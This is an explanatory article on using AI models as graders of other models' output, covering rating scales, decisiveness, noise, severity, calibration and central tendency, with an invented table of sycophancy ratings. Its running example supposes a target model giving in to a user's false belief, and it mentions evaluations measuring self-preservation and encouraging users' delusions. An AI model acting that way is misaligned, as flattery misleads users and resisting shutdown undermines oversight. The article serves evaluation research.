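# Choosing Grader Models for Decisiveness, and What the Choice Does to Findings

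## What is a grader model, and when is it decisive?

A grader model is an AI model that scores or labels the output of another model, the target model. Researchers also call it a judge, an autograder or a labeling model. They use graders because evaluations now produce far more text than people can read. A safety test may run hundreds of conversations with each of a dozen target models, and the grader identifies the ones in which the target lied, flattered or refused. Most graders are ordinary large language models with grading instructions.

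Suppose a researcher is studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In one transcript a user insists on a false belief, and the target model first doubts it and then gives way. The researcher asks two graders how sycophantic the target was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Grader A answers 5 and grader B answers 9. Which rating should the researcher prefer? The 9 puts the transcript firmly on one side. The 5 may be a fair description of a target that wavered. The two numbers alone can't settle it, because they don't show how each grader uses its scale. For that the researcher needs more transcripts, such as the eight in this invented table:

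| Transcript | Target model | Grader A | Grader B | Grader B, second run | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | X | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | X | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | X | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | Y | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | Y | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | Y | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | Y | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Transcript 1 is the one just described. Target models X and Y answered the same four prompts in the same order, so transcripts 1 and 5 share a prompt, as do 2 and 6, and so on. The last column shows a human panel's average rating.

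### From rubric to result

Grading starts with a rubric, the written statement of what the grader should look for and what each rating means. A program puts the rubric into a prompt with the item to be rated, which may be one answer, a pair of answers or a whole transcript. The grader replies, often with some reasoning followed by a verdict. The program extracts the verdict from each reply, then combines the verdicts for all the items into a result.

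*Model Grading*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, shows these steps in working code. The default template has slots for the question, the target model's answer and the grading criterion, along with instructions for the grader to reason first and end with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Inspect takes the last grade in the reply, so a grade mentioned during the reasoning doesn't count. Researchers can allow partial credit, which Inspect converts to 0.5. They can also use several graders, in which case a grade stands only if more than half of them give it.

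Extracting the grade from a reply involves choices that can change a result. When Inspect finds no grade in a reply, it leaves the item unscored and excludes it from the averages. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service that the company is now phasing out, a reply that isn't a number counts as 0. A grader that sometimes declines to rate would therefore reduce the number of scored items in Inspect but lower the average in OpenAI's service.

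Some researchers skip the grader's written verdict and use the probabilities it assigns to its possible next words. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using this method with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5, which Anthropic used as a check, doesn't make its probabilities available, so Anthropic had to use its written output and could not match the two graders' confidence thresholds exactly.

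The simplest way to combine ratings is the mean, which is exactly 5 for both graders in the table. A ranking orders the target models by their means, or by how often each one beats the others. X ranks above Y with either grader. A threshold rate is the share of items whose rating passes a fixed cut-off, and researchers often report it as the frequency of a behavior. With a cut-off of 7, the sycophancy rate is three in eight transcripts with grader B and zero with grader A.

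Published alignment results often take this last form. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that generates test conversations for a behavior the researcher chooses. A grader rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behavior, and the main figure reported is the share of conversations rated 7 or above. The tool can also report the mean rating. Gupta and colleagues used it to compare 16 target models on four behaviors, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior.

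### Rating formats

A single score from 1 to 10 is only one of the formats in use. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, ran ten language models as graders in four formats on the same answers:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good"
- a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is good, scored by the probability of "yes" relative to "no"
- a comparison with a fixed reference answer, from −2 to +2, where 0 is a tie

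In a comparison format, the grader picks the better of two answers, and the prompt may or may not allow a tie. The order of the answers can affect the result, a problem that single scores don't have. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a target model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Careful researchers therefore run each comparison in both orders.

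In categorical grading, the grader assigns a label such as "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic". The researcher can add "mixed" for a neutral judgment of the transcript and "cannot assess" for an abstention, where the grader gives no judgment. A plain 1-to-10 scale has no separate option for abstaining, so grader A's 5 on transcript 1 might mean either "moderately sycophantic" or "cannot assess".

Even the choice of rating scale can change a grader's scores after they are converted to a common range, though researchers tend to assume it doesn't. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers under the same criteria on thirteen scales, then converted the ratings to 0–100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, two ordinary scales, 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, gave averages of 97.4 and 93.3, while an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48 gave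 89.9.

A scale can also carry an unintended meaning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that graders rating toxicity from −3 to 3 scored it 0.31 points higher than human raters on average, after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale. They suggest this is probably because the graders treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as halfway up the scale.

### Measuring decisiveness

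Decisiveness is a grader's tendency to give ratings far from the middle of the scale, or preferences far from a tie. Several simple measures capture parts of it.

The usual measure of a grader's spread is the standard deviation of its ratings across items, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each rating and the grader's own mean. Grader A has four ratings at distance 0 and four at distance 1, which gives 0.71. Grader B's standard deviation is 3, and the people's is 1.5. Some studies publish these figures. For example, *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) lists the mean and standard deviation of each of its five graders on each of five rubric dimensions.

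Counting ratings is an even easier way to measure decisiveness. A ten-point scale has no single midpoint, so 5 and 6 together count as the middle. Six of grader A's eight ratings fall there, and none of grader B's do. If 1, 2, 9 and 10 count as extreme, half of grader B's ratings are extreme and none of grader A's are. The tie rate is the share of comparisons in which two answers get the same rating. Grader A gives X and Y the same rating on two of the four prompts, and grader B does so on one.

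These measures can disagree. A grader that rates every transcript 9 or 10 gives only extreme ratings, but its ratings have little spread and many ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports something close to this, with graders bunching their scores near the top of the scale. The experimenters took pairs of answers where GPT-4 preferred one and checked whether a grader scored that answer strictly higher on a 1-to-5 scale. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so for 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B for only 16.9%.

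Gera and colleagues define decisiveness at the level of whole target models. For every pair of targets, they compute a win rate, the share of untied prompts on which one target scored higher. They compare this win rate with the one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Some graders exaggerate the human preference. Where people favored the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to favor it more than 90% of the time.

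Gera and colleagues summarize the pattern with a single number, alpha. They fit a curve from human win rates to grader win rates, using the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to alpha. When alpha is 1, the curve is a straight line and the grader's win rates match the human ones. When alpha is above 1, the curve is S-shaped and the grader's win rates are closer to 0 or 1. For example, an alpha of 2 turns a human win rate *w* into 3*w*² − 2*w*³, so 0.80 becomes about 0.90. When alpha is below 1, the grader is less decisive than the human voters.

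Because win rates leave out ties, this definition can disagree with the simpler ones. Grader A puts X ahead on both of its untied prompts, and grader B does so on all three of its own. Each has a win rate of 100% for X, so they are equally decisive by this definition, even though A looks more cautious. A grader can also look decisive in its individual scores but not in its win rates. In the yes-or-no format, Gera and colleagues found individual scores very close to 0 or 1, but win rates no more extreme than the human ones and sometimes less so. Anyone who calls a grader decisive should say which measure they mean.

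### Four things that go by the name of variance

Spread across items is the variation down one grader's column, and it is what the standard deviations of 0.71 and 3 describe.

Run-to-run noise is the variation when one grader rates the same item again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second request can bring a different rating. On its second run, grader B lowers transcript 1 from 9 to 6 and raises transcript 7 from 4 to 7. Three transcripts still pass the cut-off of 7, but transcript 7 has replaced transcript 1 among them. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for their pair, and on one question 56% did. This was a hard test, because the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. The amount of noise also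 varies a good deal between graders. When Gupta and colleagues had graders rate 50 transcripts five times each, Claude models almost never changed a score and GPT-5 often did.

Run-to-run noise is also easy to miss. When Anand first tried to measure it, 99.8% of the repeat requests returned stored copies of the earlier reply, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

Disagreement between graders is the variation across columns for one item, such as the 4-point gap between graders A and B on transcript 1. It can be much larger than the noise within a single grader. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three graders on the same item was two to four times that of one grader over ten runs.

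The evaluation is usually meant to measure differences between target models. Grader A scores X at 5.5 and Y at 4.5, a gap of 1 point. Grader B scores them at 7.5 and 2.5, a gap of 5 points. The gap in people's scores is 2.5 points. A target model's answers also vary when it gets the same prompt again. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separates this variation from grader noise by re-grading fixed answers as well as collecting new ones, and the targets' variation was roughly 1.6 to 3.1 times the graders'.

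With enough ratings, a statistician can divide the total variance among its sources. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve graders mark 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. Differences between essays made up 56.7% of the variance, and differences in how harshly the graders marked overall made up 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from graders reacting differently to particular essays, and 7.8% from repeat runs. The texts' share was smaller in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), at 34.4%.

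Anand similarly divided the variance in scores on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. The target models, which were the object of interest, accounted for just 4.1–4.5% of it. The three studies used different designs, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in each, much of the variation in the ratings had little to do with what the researcher wanted to measure.

### Severity, correlation, calibration and reliability

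Severity is how low a grader rates overall, compared with other graders or with people. Graders A and B both average 5 and the people average 6, so each grader is severe by one point. The term comes from essay marking, where a low mark is harsh. A low rating is lenient on a scale where higher ratings mean more sycophancy, so it helps to check whether high ratings are good or bad.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the human rating. It is 1 point for grader A and 1.75 points for grader B.

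A grader's severity matters most for rates that depend on a score cutoff, such as failure rates. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three graders rated chatbot conversations for psychological safety, with higher scores meaning safer behavior. The mean score was 4.56 from Gemini, 4.05 from GPT-5 and 3.67 from Claude. In the crisis conversations, 9.7% of turns counted as failures under Gemini's ratings and 30.8% under Claude's.

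Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. It doesn't measure severity or spread, so Graders A and B each correlate with the people at 0.94 even though they use the scale so differently. Sunkavalli found the same thing in real data. The twelve graders' average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

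Calibration is the match between how extreme or confident ratings are and how often they are right. Grader B gives a 9 to transcripts 1 and 4, and the people rate both at 7 or above. It gives a 1 and a 2 to transcripts 6 and 8, which the people rate at 4, not far below the middle. Its high ratings match the people's better than its low ones do, though a real check would need far more than four transcripts. Gupta and colleagues checked calibration because their headline figure depends on a cut-off. They sorted 40 transcripts into low, medium and high, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with human labels most consistently in the low and high groups.

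Reliability is the extent to which ratings reflect stable differences between items rather than noise. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in repeated ratings that comes from the items. Yagubyan writes that values below 0.60 conventionally count as poor to moderate reliability. A reliable grader can still be wrong. Nine of Sunkavalli's twelve graders reached 0.80 on a related measure with a single rating per essay, and the other three needed only two. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best grader's ratings differed more from the human marks than two trained human markers' ratings differed from each other.

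## Why do researchers prefer graders that spread their ratings?

In the example table, grader A's ratings are closer on average to the human ratings than grader B's, and both graders' ratings correlate equally well with the human ratings. A researcher might still choose grader B because its ratings are easier to use.

Researchers prefer graders that spread their ratings partly because they produce fewer ties. Equal ratings don't help anyone who wants to keep the better of two answers or rank a dozen target models. With grader A's two ties, half of the choices between X and Y would have to be made at random. In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to pick a team of four models from ten candidates, so they had another language model interview each candidate and score it from 1 to 10. All ten scored 9 or 9.5, even though their answers visibly differed in quality.

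Noise also hides differences between answers more easily when a grader's ratings are close together. In the experiments for *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, each grader rated each answer ten times, and one rating in five, and often more, differed from the grader's most frequent rating for that answer. Grader A rates X and Y only one point apart, so a one-point error can hide the difference. Grader B rates them five points apart, though its errors can be as large as three points.

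Fixed cut-offs add another problem, because only ratings that reach the cut-off count. People rated three of the eight transcripts at 7 or above, but grader A rated none that high. Lowering the cut-off to 6 would catch two of the three, but the resulting rate would not be comparable with rates that use 7.

### Selecting on spread itself

Judgemark, a test of graders on the benchmark site EQ-Bench, is the clearest case of rewarding spread. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes the original version, in which a grader scores 19 pieces of creative writing by each of 19 target models against 36 criteria. Half of the grader's final result depends on how well its scores correlate with other rankings of the same targets. A quarter comes from the standard deviation of the targets' scores, which EQ-Bench calls "a rough proxy for discriminative power". The last quarter comes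 from an F-statistic, which compares the differences between targets with the variation among pieces by the same target.

The F-statistic can detect consistent separation. In the example table it is 6 for grader A and 13.6 for grader B, because grader B's gap between X and Y is large relative to the scatter within each. The standard deviation is easier to inflate. If grader A's ratings all moved twice as far from 5, its standard deviation would double while its correlations and F-statistic stayed the same. Its Judgemark result would go up even though the ratings contained no new information. Of these measures, only the correlations guard against a grader that consistently favors one target for a bad reason, such as longer answers.

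Researchers also use spread to compare grading prompts. *RubricOpt* (2026), which describes a method for revising rubrics, has a target model score its own answers on several factors from 0 to 4. With an older prompt, 288 answers got only four different combinations of scores, and at least two of the factors were perfectly correlated. The newer prompt produced 822 combinations, but these can't come from the same 288 answers and apparently cover 108,685, so the count doesn't show that the newer prompt gives more varied scores. The average correlation between factors is a fairer comparison, and it was 0.378 with the older prompt and 0.195 with the newer one. Checking correlations can reveal a grader that repeats one overall impression under several headings, but it can't show whether the scores are right. To test that, a second model rescored 1,200 answers, and agreement averaged 0.741 on the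 items where the second model gave a decisive score.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, used spread to choose criteria rather than graders. Their benchmark tests whether a model can adapt its style to a user. They started with 97 traits of users' prompts and 112 traits of responses, had a grader score 10,000 texts of each kind, and dropped any trait whose scores had an entropy below 1.5 bits. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread across the scores in use. Two scores used equally often give 1 bit, and three give about 1.58. The filter kept 67 prompt traits and 88 response traits.

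Entropy ignores the distance between scores. Grader A's 4s, 5s and 6s have an entropy of exactly 1.5 bits, and so would 1s, 5s and 10s in the same proportions. Low entropy can also mean that the texts really are alike on a trait, which makes the trait useless for the benchmark but isn't a fault in the grader.

Researchers rarely write that they chose or dropped a grader because it gave too many neutral ratings, which is a separate practice from keeping the grader and dropping neutral answers from preference data. The closest example is *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which tests whether ten graders favor their own work. It describes Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 as "non-discriminating", and its main result did not change when a robustness check excluded them. The argument for excluding them is that their near-zero gaps count as evidence against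 self-preference but may not be evidence either way. But excluding them comes close to selecting on the effect under study. Another analysis in the paper keeps all ten graders and lets the size of the effect differ between them, and finds that it differs considerably.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) leaves two of its 21 graders out of its main analyses because their verdicts seem decisive but mostly depend on the order of the answers. Both are small Qwen models that picked the second answer about 80% of the time, even after the experimenters swapped the answers.

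### Agreement with people

Researchers more often choose a grader because its ratings agree with people's. Gupta and colleagues chose the grader for Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, this way, though Bloom's main figure depends on high ratings and its grader could easily be mistaken for one chosen for spread. After settling the grading prompt, they labeled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors and several types of conversation, and had eleven models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

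A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two sets of ratings. A grader that put all 40 transcripts in the right order but never went above 6 would have a perfect correlation of 1, and Bloom would then report that no target showed the behavior. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked separately at the two ends of the scale, where Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently. They care less about matching the whole distribution than about whether the grader is "well-calibrated at the extremes". In the few cases where the grader and people disagreed on whether a transcript should be rated low or high, they found no systematic error. Some of those transcripts were full of jargon, and others involved borderline behavior.

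So the priority was the accuracy of extreme ratings, not their number. A grader that gave many 9s would do badly on this test if people had rated the same transcripts 4.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably favored the two Claude models, because they had refined the prompts around those models' mistakes. The sample of forty transcripts is also small, averaging only three or four per behavior. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92.

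The repeat ratings gave another reason to be careful with GPT-5. Its ratings varied a lot from run to run in the tests for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, and even more without extended reasoning. This noise also grew with a transcript's average score, which is a problem with a cut-off of 7 because the noise is greatest in the part of the scale that decides the result. Noise also spreads out a grader's ratings, so a researcher who looked only at spread might have counted it in GPT-5's favor.

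Gupta and colleagues did look for wide separation in another part of Bloom. They compared four rollout models, which play the user in each conversation. For each one, they measured the gap between the ratings of an ordinary Claude model and those of the same model instructed to show a quirk, such as getting peppier as the conversation went on. Opus 4.1 did all the grading. With GPT-5 as the rollout model, the peppy version scored only about 1 point above the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points for the other rollout models. Opus 4.1 was the rollout model that produced the widest separation overall.

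A wide gap is good evidence here because the experimenters themselves had altered one of the targets. But a missing gap doesn't always mean the measurement is faulty. In an earlier test with ten quirks, Bloom failed to separate the targets on self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

To choose a grader, *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, had three legal experts grade answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area. It picked Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview over GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max because Gemini's scores correlated most closely with the experts'. Correlation measures whether a grader puts answers in roughly the right order, but not how harshly it grades, as Sunkavalli's essay graders showed.

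Selecting graders by their agreement with an average human rating can favor a grader that stays near the middle. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave one disputed answer in a Thai bar exam 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. Three language models gave it between 5.5 and 6, closer to the average than any examiner. The study itself warns that minority views can be lost. Two of the three examiners tended to read the marking rules the same way, so a grader that shared the third examiner's reading would agree less with the average and be less likely to be selected.

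Some researchers look for low variance between graders' ratings of the same item, rather than across items. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, had three graders rate 30 samples on scales of 5 to 10 points. It adopted the 5-point scale because that produced the most agreement, with exact matches on 40% of samples, and the least variance between graders. This method can identify a scale that graders use similarly, but agreement is easier to reach on a coarse scale, and graders would also agree perfectly if they all rated every sample 3.

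### Opposite instructions and known examples

Human labels are hard to get for matters of style, so Spohn and colleagues chose their grader without them. Each candidate scored the same answers twice, once for how well an answer followed a trait such as "persuasive" and once for how well it avoided that trait. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two scores should add up to about 11. A grader that gives 8 and 3 is balanced, while one that gives 8 and 8 is giving high scores whichever way the prompt asks. They also wanted the two scores to move in opposite directions from one answer to the next, with a correlation near −1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on both tests and ran much faster than the two Qwen models that had similar results.

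Balance alone can't detect a grader that stays in the middle, because 5 and 6 also add up to 11. The correlation would detect it if its scores never changed. But a grader that only moved between 5 and 6, always in opposite directions, would pass both tests, as would one that consistently applied the wrong meaning of "persuasive".

Another approach is to use anchor examples, items whose quality the researcher already knows. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had graders rate known correct and known wrong answers on a five-point scale. Without a reference answer, the averages were 3.91 and 2.32, or 1.59 points apart. With the reference answer in the prompt, they were 4.90 and 1.60, or 3.30 points apart. The experimenters used the ratings made with the reference to define the ends of their scale, but their graders rated the experimental answers without it, the condition in which the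 separation was about half as large.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used anchors to choose a prompt in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a study of how accurately written criteria can predict people's preferences for creative work. For each of two graders, they picked the one of five scoring templates that did best at separating the anchors and getting an answer from the grader. They chose without looking at the human preferences they would predict, so they couldn't tune the choice to the result. The result hardly depended on the template anyway. Anchors also helped them interpret weak results. In a task about the follower counts of online novels, their graders separated the anchors poorly, and Spangher and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to this measurement problem.

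But anchors tend to be clear cases, so a grader can separate right answers from wrong ones and still have trouble with a target that wavers, like the one in transcript 1. Wide separation can also come from something superficial. In one experiment, Spohn and colleagues told a target model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The average personalization rating from gpt-oss-120b rose from 1.90 to 8.89. When the grader had a user profile to check against, the average rose only from 4.87 to 5.48.

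### Prompts that order the grader to differentiate

Researchers can also keep the same grader and push it to spread its scores, as Cao and colleagues did with their ten candidates. Their original prompt set strict standards for each score and warned against rewarding fluency, but the scores still bunched at the top. They then showed the grader all ten interviews side by side, without the models' names, and required it to give different scores to candidates whose answers differed in quality. It could repeat a score only if the answers were "genuinely indistinguishable". If any ties remained, they had the grader rank the tied candidates and converted the ranks into fractions of a point.

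Side-by-side scoring can reveal differences that a grader misses when it sees one interview at a time. Cao and colleagues recommend the selection method as a whole for pools that may contain malicious models, which suggests that its scores carry some information. The final step is harder to defend because it produces ten different scores even if two candidates are equally good. A researcher could test this by including two copies of the same interview and measuring the gap between their scores.

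Overton tried a milder version in *LLM-as-a-Judge*. In that study, gpt-oss-120b rated four models' explanations in a sentiment-analysis task, using a sample of 400 observations and nine criteria. The ratings were very generous, so Overton added three lines to the prompt, including an instruction to act as an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". The average ratings fell and the distributions widened, although relevance stayed at or just below a perfect 5 for all four models.

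Averaged over the nine criteria, the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated models grew from 0.03 to 0.10 points. Most of the increase came from gpt-oss-120b, which was also the grader and fell from nearly tied for first place to last. Its coherence rating dropped from 4.86 to 3.63, while the other three models lost about half a point or less. Overton suggests that the harsh prompt made the grader lower its own ratings too much. Human ratings of the same explanations would be needed to tell whether the lower ratings reflect a real weakness.

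## Why do grader models bunch their ratings?

Graders can bunch their ratings anywhere on a scale. Grader A's ratings in the example table stay between 4 and 6, while the grader that interviewed Cao and colleagues' ten candidates scored them all near the top. Only grader A shows central tendency, which means using the middle of the scale more than the items warrant. The causes of bunching can also differ, and in some cases bunching is sensible.

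### Shrinkage under uncertainty

A grader that can't judge items precisely will make smaller errors on average if it moves its ratings toward the mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose the true quality of the items has a variance of 1. The grader only has an observation, which is the true quality plus a random error with variance *v*. It starts from the average and moves a fraction *w* of the way toward the observation. If *w* is small, the grader underrates strong items and overrates weak ones. If *w* is large, its ratings include more of the random error. The average squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*²*v*, and it is smallest when its derivative, −2(1 − *w*) + 2*wv*, equals zero. That gives:

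best guess = *w* × observation + (1 − *w*) × average, where *w* = 1/(1 + *v*)

For example, suppose a transcript looks like a 9 on a scale where the average is 5. If the error varies as much as true quality does, *v* is 1, *w* is one half and the best guess is 7. If the error variance is three times as large, *w* is one quarter and the best guess is 6.

Shrinkage can change the order of the items, but only if the grader's uncertainty differs between them. For example, a confusing transcript that looks like a 9 drops to 6 when *v* is 3, while a clearer one that looks like an 8 drops only to 7.25 when *v* is one third.

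The formula also shows how much a grader should bunch its ratings because of uncertainty. The best guesses have a variance of *w*, and their correlation with true quality is the square root of *w*. Their standard deviation should therefore equal the correlation times the standard deviation of true quality. In the example table, the people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and both graders correlate with them at 0.94. If the people's ratings are the truth, a grader with that correlation should have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Grader A's is 0.71, so it bunches its ratings about twice as tightly as its uncertainty justifies. Grader B's is 3, which is about twice as large as it should be.

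### Shrinking toward which average?

Psychologists found this inward pull in people long before anyone used language models as graders. A 1910 article, reprinted in Hollingworth's *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913), named it the central tendency of judgment. In one experiment, ten students looked at a gray square for five seconds, waited five seconds and then tried to pick the same size from 30 squares on a wall. Each series had five sizes, and the next series dropped the smallest square and added a larger one. On average, the students judged a 7 cm square 0.21 cm too small when it was the largest in its series and 0.31 cm too large when it was the smallest.

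Hollingworth thought people adapt to the middle of a series and come to expect it, but he did not link this to uncertainty. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea made that link in 2000 with their category adjustment model. *Reply to Duffy and Smith's (2018) reexamination* (Crawford, 2019) describes a person's estimate in this model as a weighted average of a noisy memory and the category mean, with more weight on whichever is more precise. This is the formula above, with a memory in place of the observation.

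Psychologists still disagree about what people shrink their estimates toward. *On the Category Adjustment Model* (Duffy and Smith, 2017) repeated one of the experiments from 2000, having 41 people each reproduce 192 lines. Their estimates moved toward the last few lines, not toward the average of all the lines so far. Crawford reanalyzed a related pair of experiments and found both effects, though the long-run average had the stronger one.

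Grader models usually rate each item in a separate request, without access to the rest of the series. In Hollingworth's earlier experiments with arm movements, the pull toward the average largely disappeared when people judged a movement outside a series. If a grader model's ratings shrink toward an average anyway, that average must come from its training or its prompt. If either implies that most answers are good, the ratings might shrink toward 8 instead of 5 and bunch at lenient scores.

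Bunching in the middle of the scale makes weak items look better and strong items look worse. Bunching at lenient scores mainly raises the ratings of weak items, and bunching at harsh scores mainly lowers the ratings of strong ones. In all three cases, ratings rise too slowly as quality rises, so a researcher needs to check the grader's severity as well as this slope to tell the three apart.

### How noisy human scores imitate compression

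The usual test for scale compression would show it even in a perfect grader. The test sorts items by their human scores and checks whether the grader rates the low group too high and the high group too low. But human scores contain errors, so the items with the highest scores include some that are excellent and some that were scored too generously. As a group, their true quality is closer to the average than their scores suggest, an effect called regression to the mean.

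The shrinkage formula gives the size of the effect. If human error varies as much as true quality does, an essay that a person scores 2 points above average has a true quality only 1 point above average, on average. A perfect grader would rate it 1 point above average and seem 1 point too harsh. The same grader would seem 1 point too lenient on an essay scored 2 points below average. Its rating would rise by only half a point for each point that the human score rises.

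This complicates a result from Sunkavalli's audit of twelve graders on Brazilian essays. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the graders averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below on the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, but this analysis was exploratory. Across all the essays, the graders averaged about 88 points below the human scores, which accounts for part of the gap on the strongest essays. Relative to that average, their scores were about 150 points higher on the weakest fifth and 128 points lower on the strongest.

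The Brazilian essays have only one human score each, so it is impossible to tell how much of the pattern comes from errors in that score. Sunkavalli treats the figures as upper bounds and tested for compression on English essays that two trained people had scored independently. The test grouped essays by the first person's score and compared the graders with the second person. The second person is no more likely to overrate an essay because the first did, so the second person's scores fall back toward the average, as a good grader's do, and any compression beyond that comes from the grader.

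Compression held up under this test on two of the four sets of essays. On both, the gap between grader and human score moved in the direction of compression for all eleven graders. The median slope was −0.72 points on the set scored on a 5-point range and −3.28 points on the set scored on a 12-point range. A third set showed no compression, and the pattern reversed on a set of long narratives. Graders therefore compress their ratings on some tasks, but a researcher can't assume they will. Where they do, adding the same number of points to every rating won't fix it, because the error changes with the quality of the essay.

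### Compression on the ELLIPSE essays

ELLIPSE is a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had five graders score 258 of the essays. Three were the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two were versions of Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev Choice picks the most likely level, while Jev Score averages the levels, weighted by probability, and rounds the result.

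When the human label rose by one level, the graders' ratings rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels. The same calculation with one human rater's scores against the other's gives just 0.50, even though the two raters use the scale in much the same way. Their low slope comes from their disagreements, so the graders' low slopes are not enough to show severe compression.

Rao and Callison-Burch point out that 0.50 isn't quite the right benchmark for the graders, because the graders' ratings were compared with the average of two raters, which is less noisy than a single rating. A slope of 0.50 between raters implies that each rater's error varies as much as true quality. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so the formula gives a slope of roughly 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, for a grader that doesn't compress its ratings at all. All five graders have slopes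 well below that, so they do compress their ratings.

The bunching may still be no more than the graders' uncertainty justifies. If a grader were as noisy as one human rater and shrank its ratings by the best-guess formula, it would have half that slope, about 0.33, which is within the range of the five graders' slopes.

But uncertainty doesn't explain why the graders bunched their ratings at harsh scores rather than in the middle. Of the human labels, 36.3% were 4s or 5s, while no grader gave more than 4.2% of its ratings at those levels. Only one of the 1,548 human labels was a 1, but each grader gave between 30 and 376 of them. Adding one level to each of Jev Choice's ratings raised its share of exact matches from 13.4% to 50.4%. A shift like this corrects severity but not compression, because it leaves the slope unchanged, apart from the effect of ratings already at the top of the scale.

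A grader can also be accurate while using a narrow range of the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Perplexity's Decider, a model similar to Jev. With its weighted-average method, its ratings exactly matched the label 51.0% of the time, about as often as the two raters matched each other (51.4%). But only 10.8% of its ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 25.4% for the individual raters. Shrinkage would produce both the ordinary accuracy and the shortage of high ratings.

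### Avoidance of the extremes

Some human raters avoid the ends of a scale out of habit, and Sunkavalli lists central tendency among the well-documented effects in human essay marking. People differ widely in how readily they use an extreme category. Hollingworth reviews an experiment by Henmon in which people compared the lengths of lines and rated their confidence; some were "perfectly confident" in 90% of 500 judgments and others in fewer than 10%. A habit of avoiding extremes would affect clear cases as well as doubtful ones, unlike shrinkage.

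In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for the same habit in models that scored clock drawings. Doctors use the clock drawing test to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing 11:10, and a scorer rates it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three other models 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

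GPT-5's ratings were within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, but they often differed from it at the ends of the scale. People gave 97 drawings a 0, and GPT-5 gave 57 of those a 1. People gave 100 drawings a 5, and GPT-5 gave 60 of those a 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only three of those 100 a 5.

Some errors toward the middle are unavoidable because a grader can't rate a drawing above 5 or below 0. The human scores may also contain mistakes. An image model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human-scored drawings offers a fairer comparison, since it faced the same limits. It erred toward the middle in 25.6% of its ratings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower. So GPT-5 did have an extra pull toward the middle, but a smaller one than the errors at the ends of the scale suggest.

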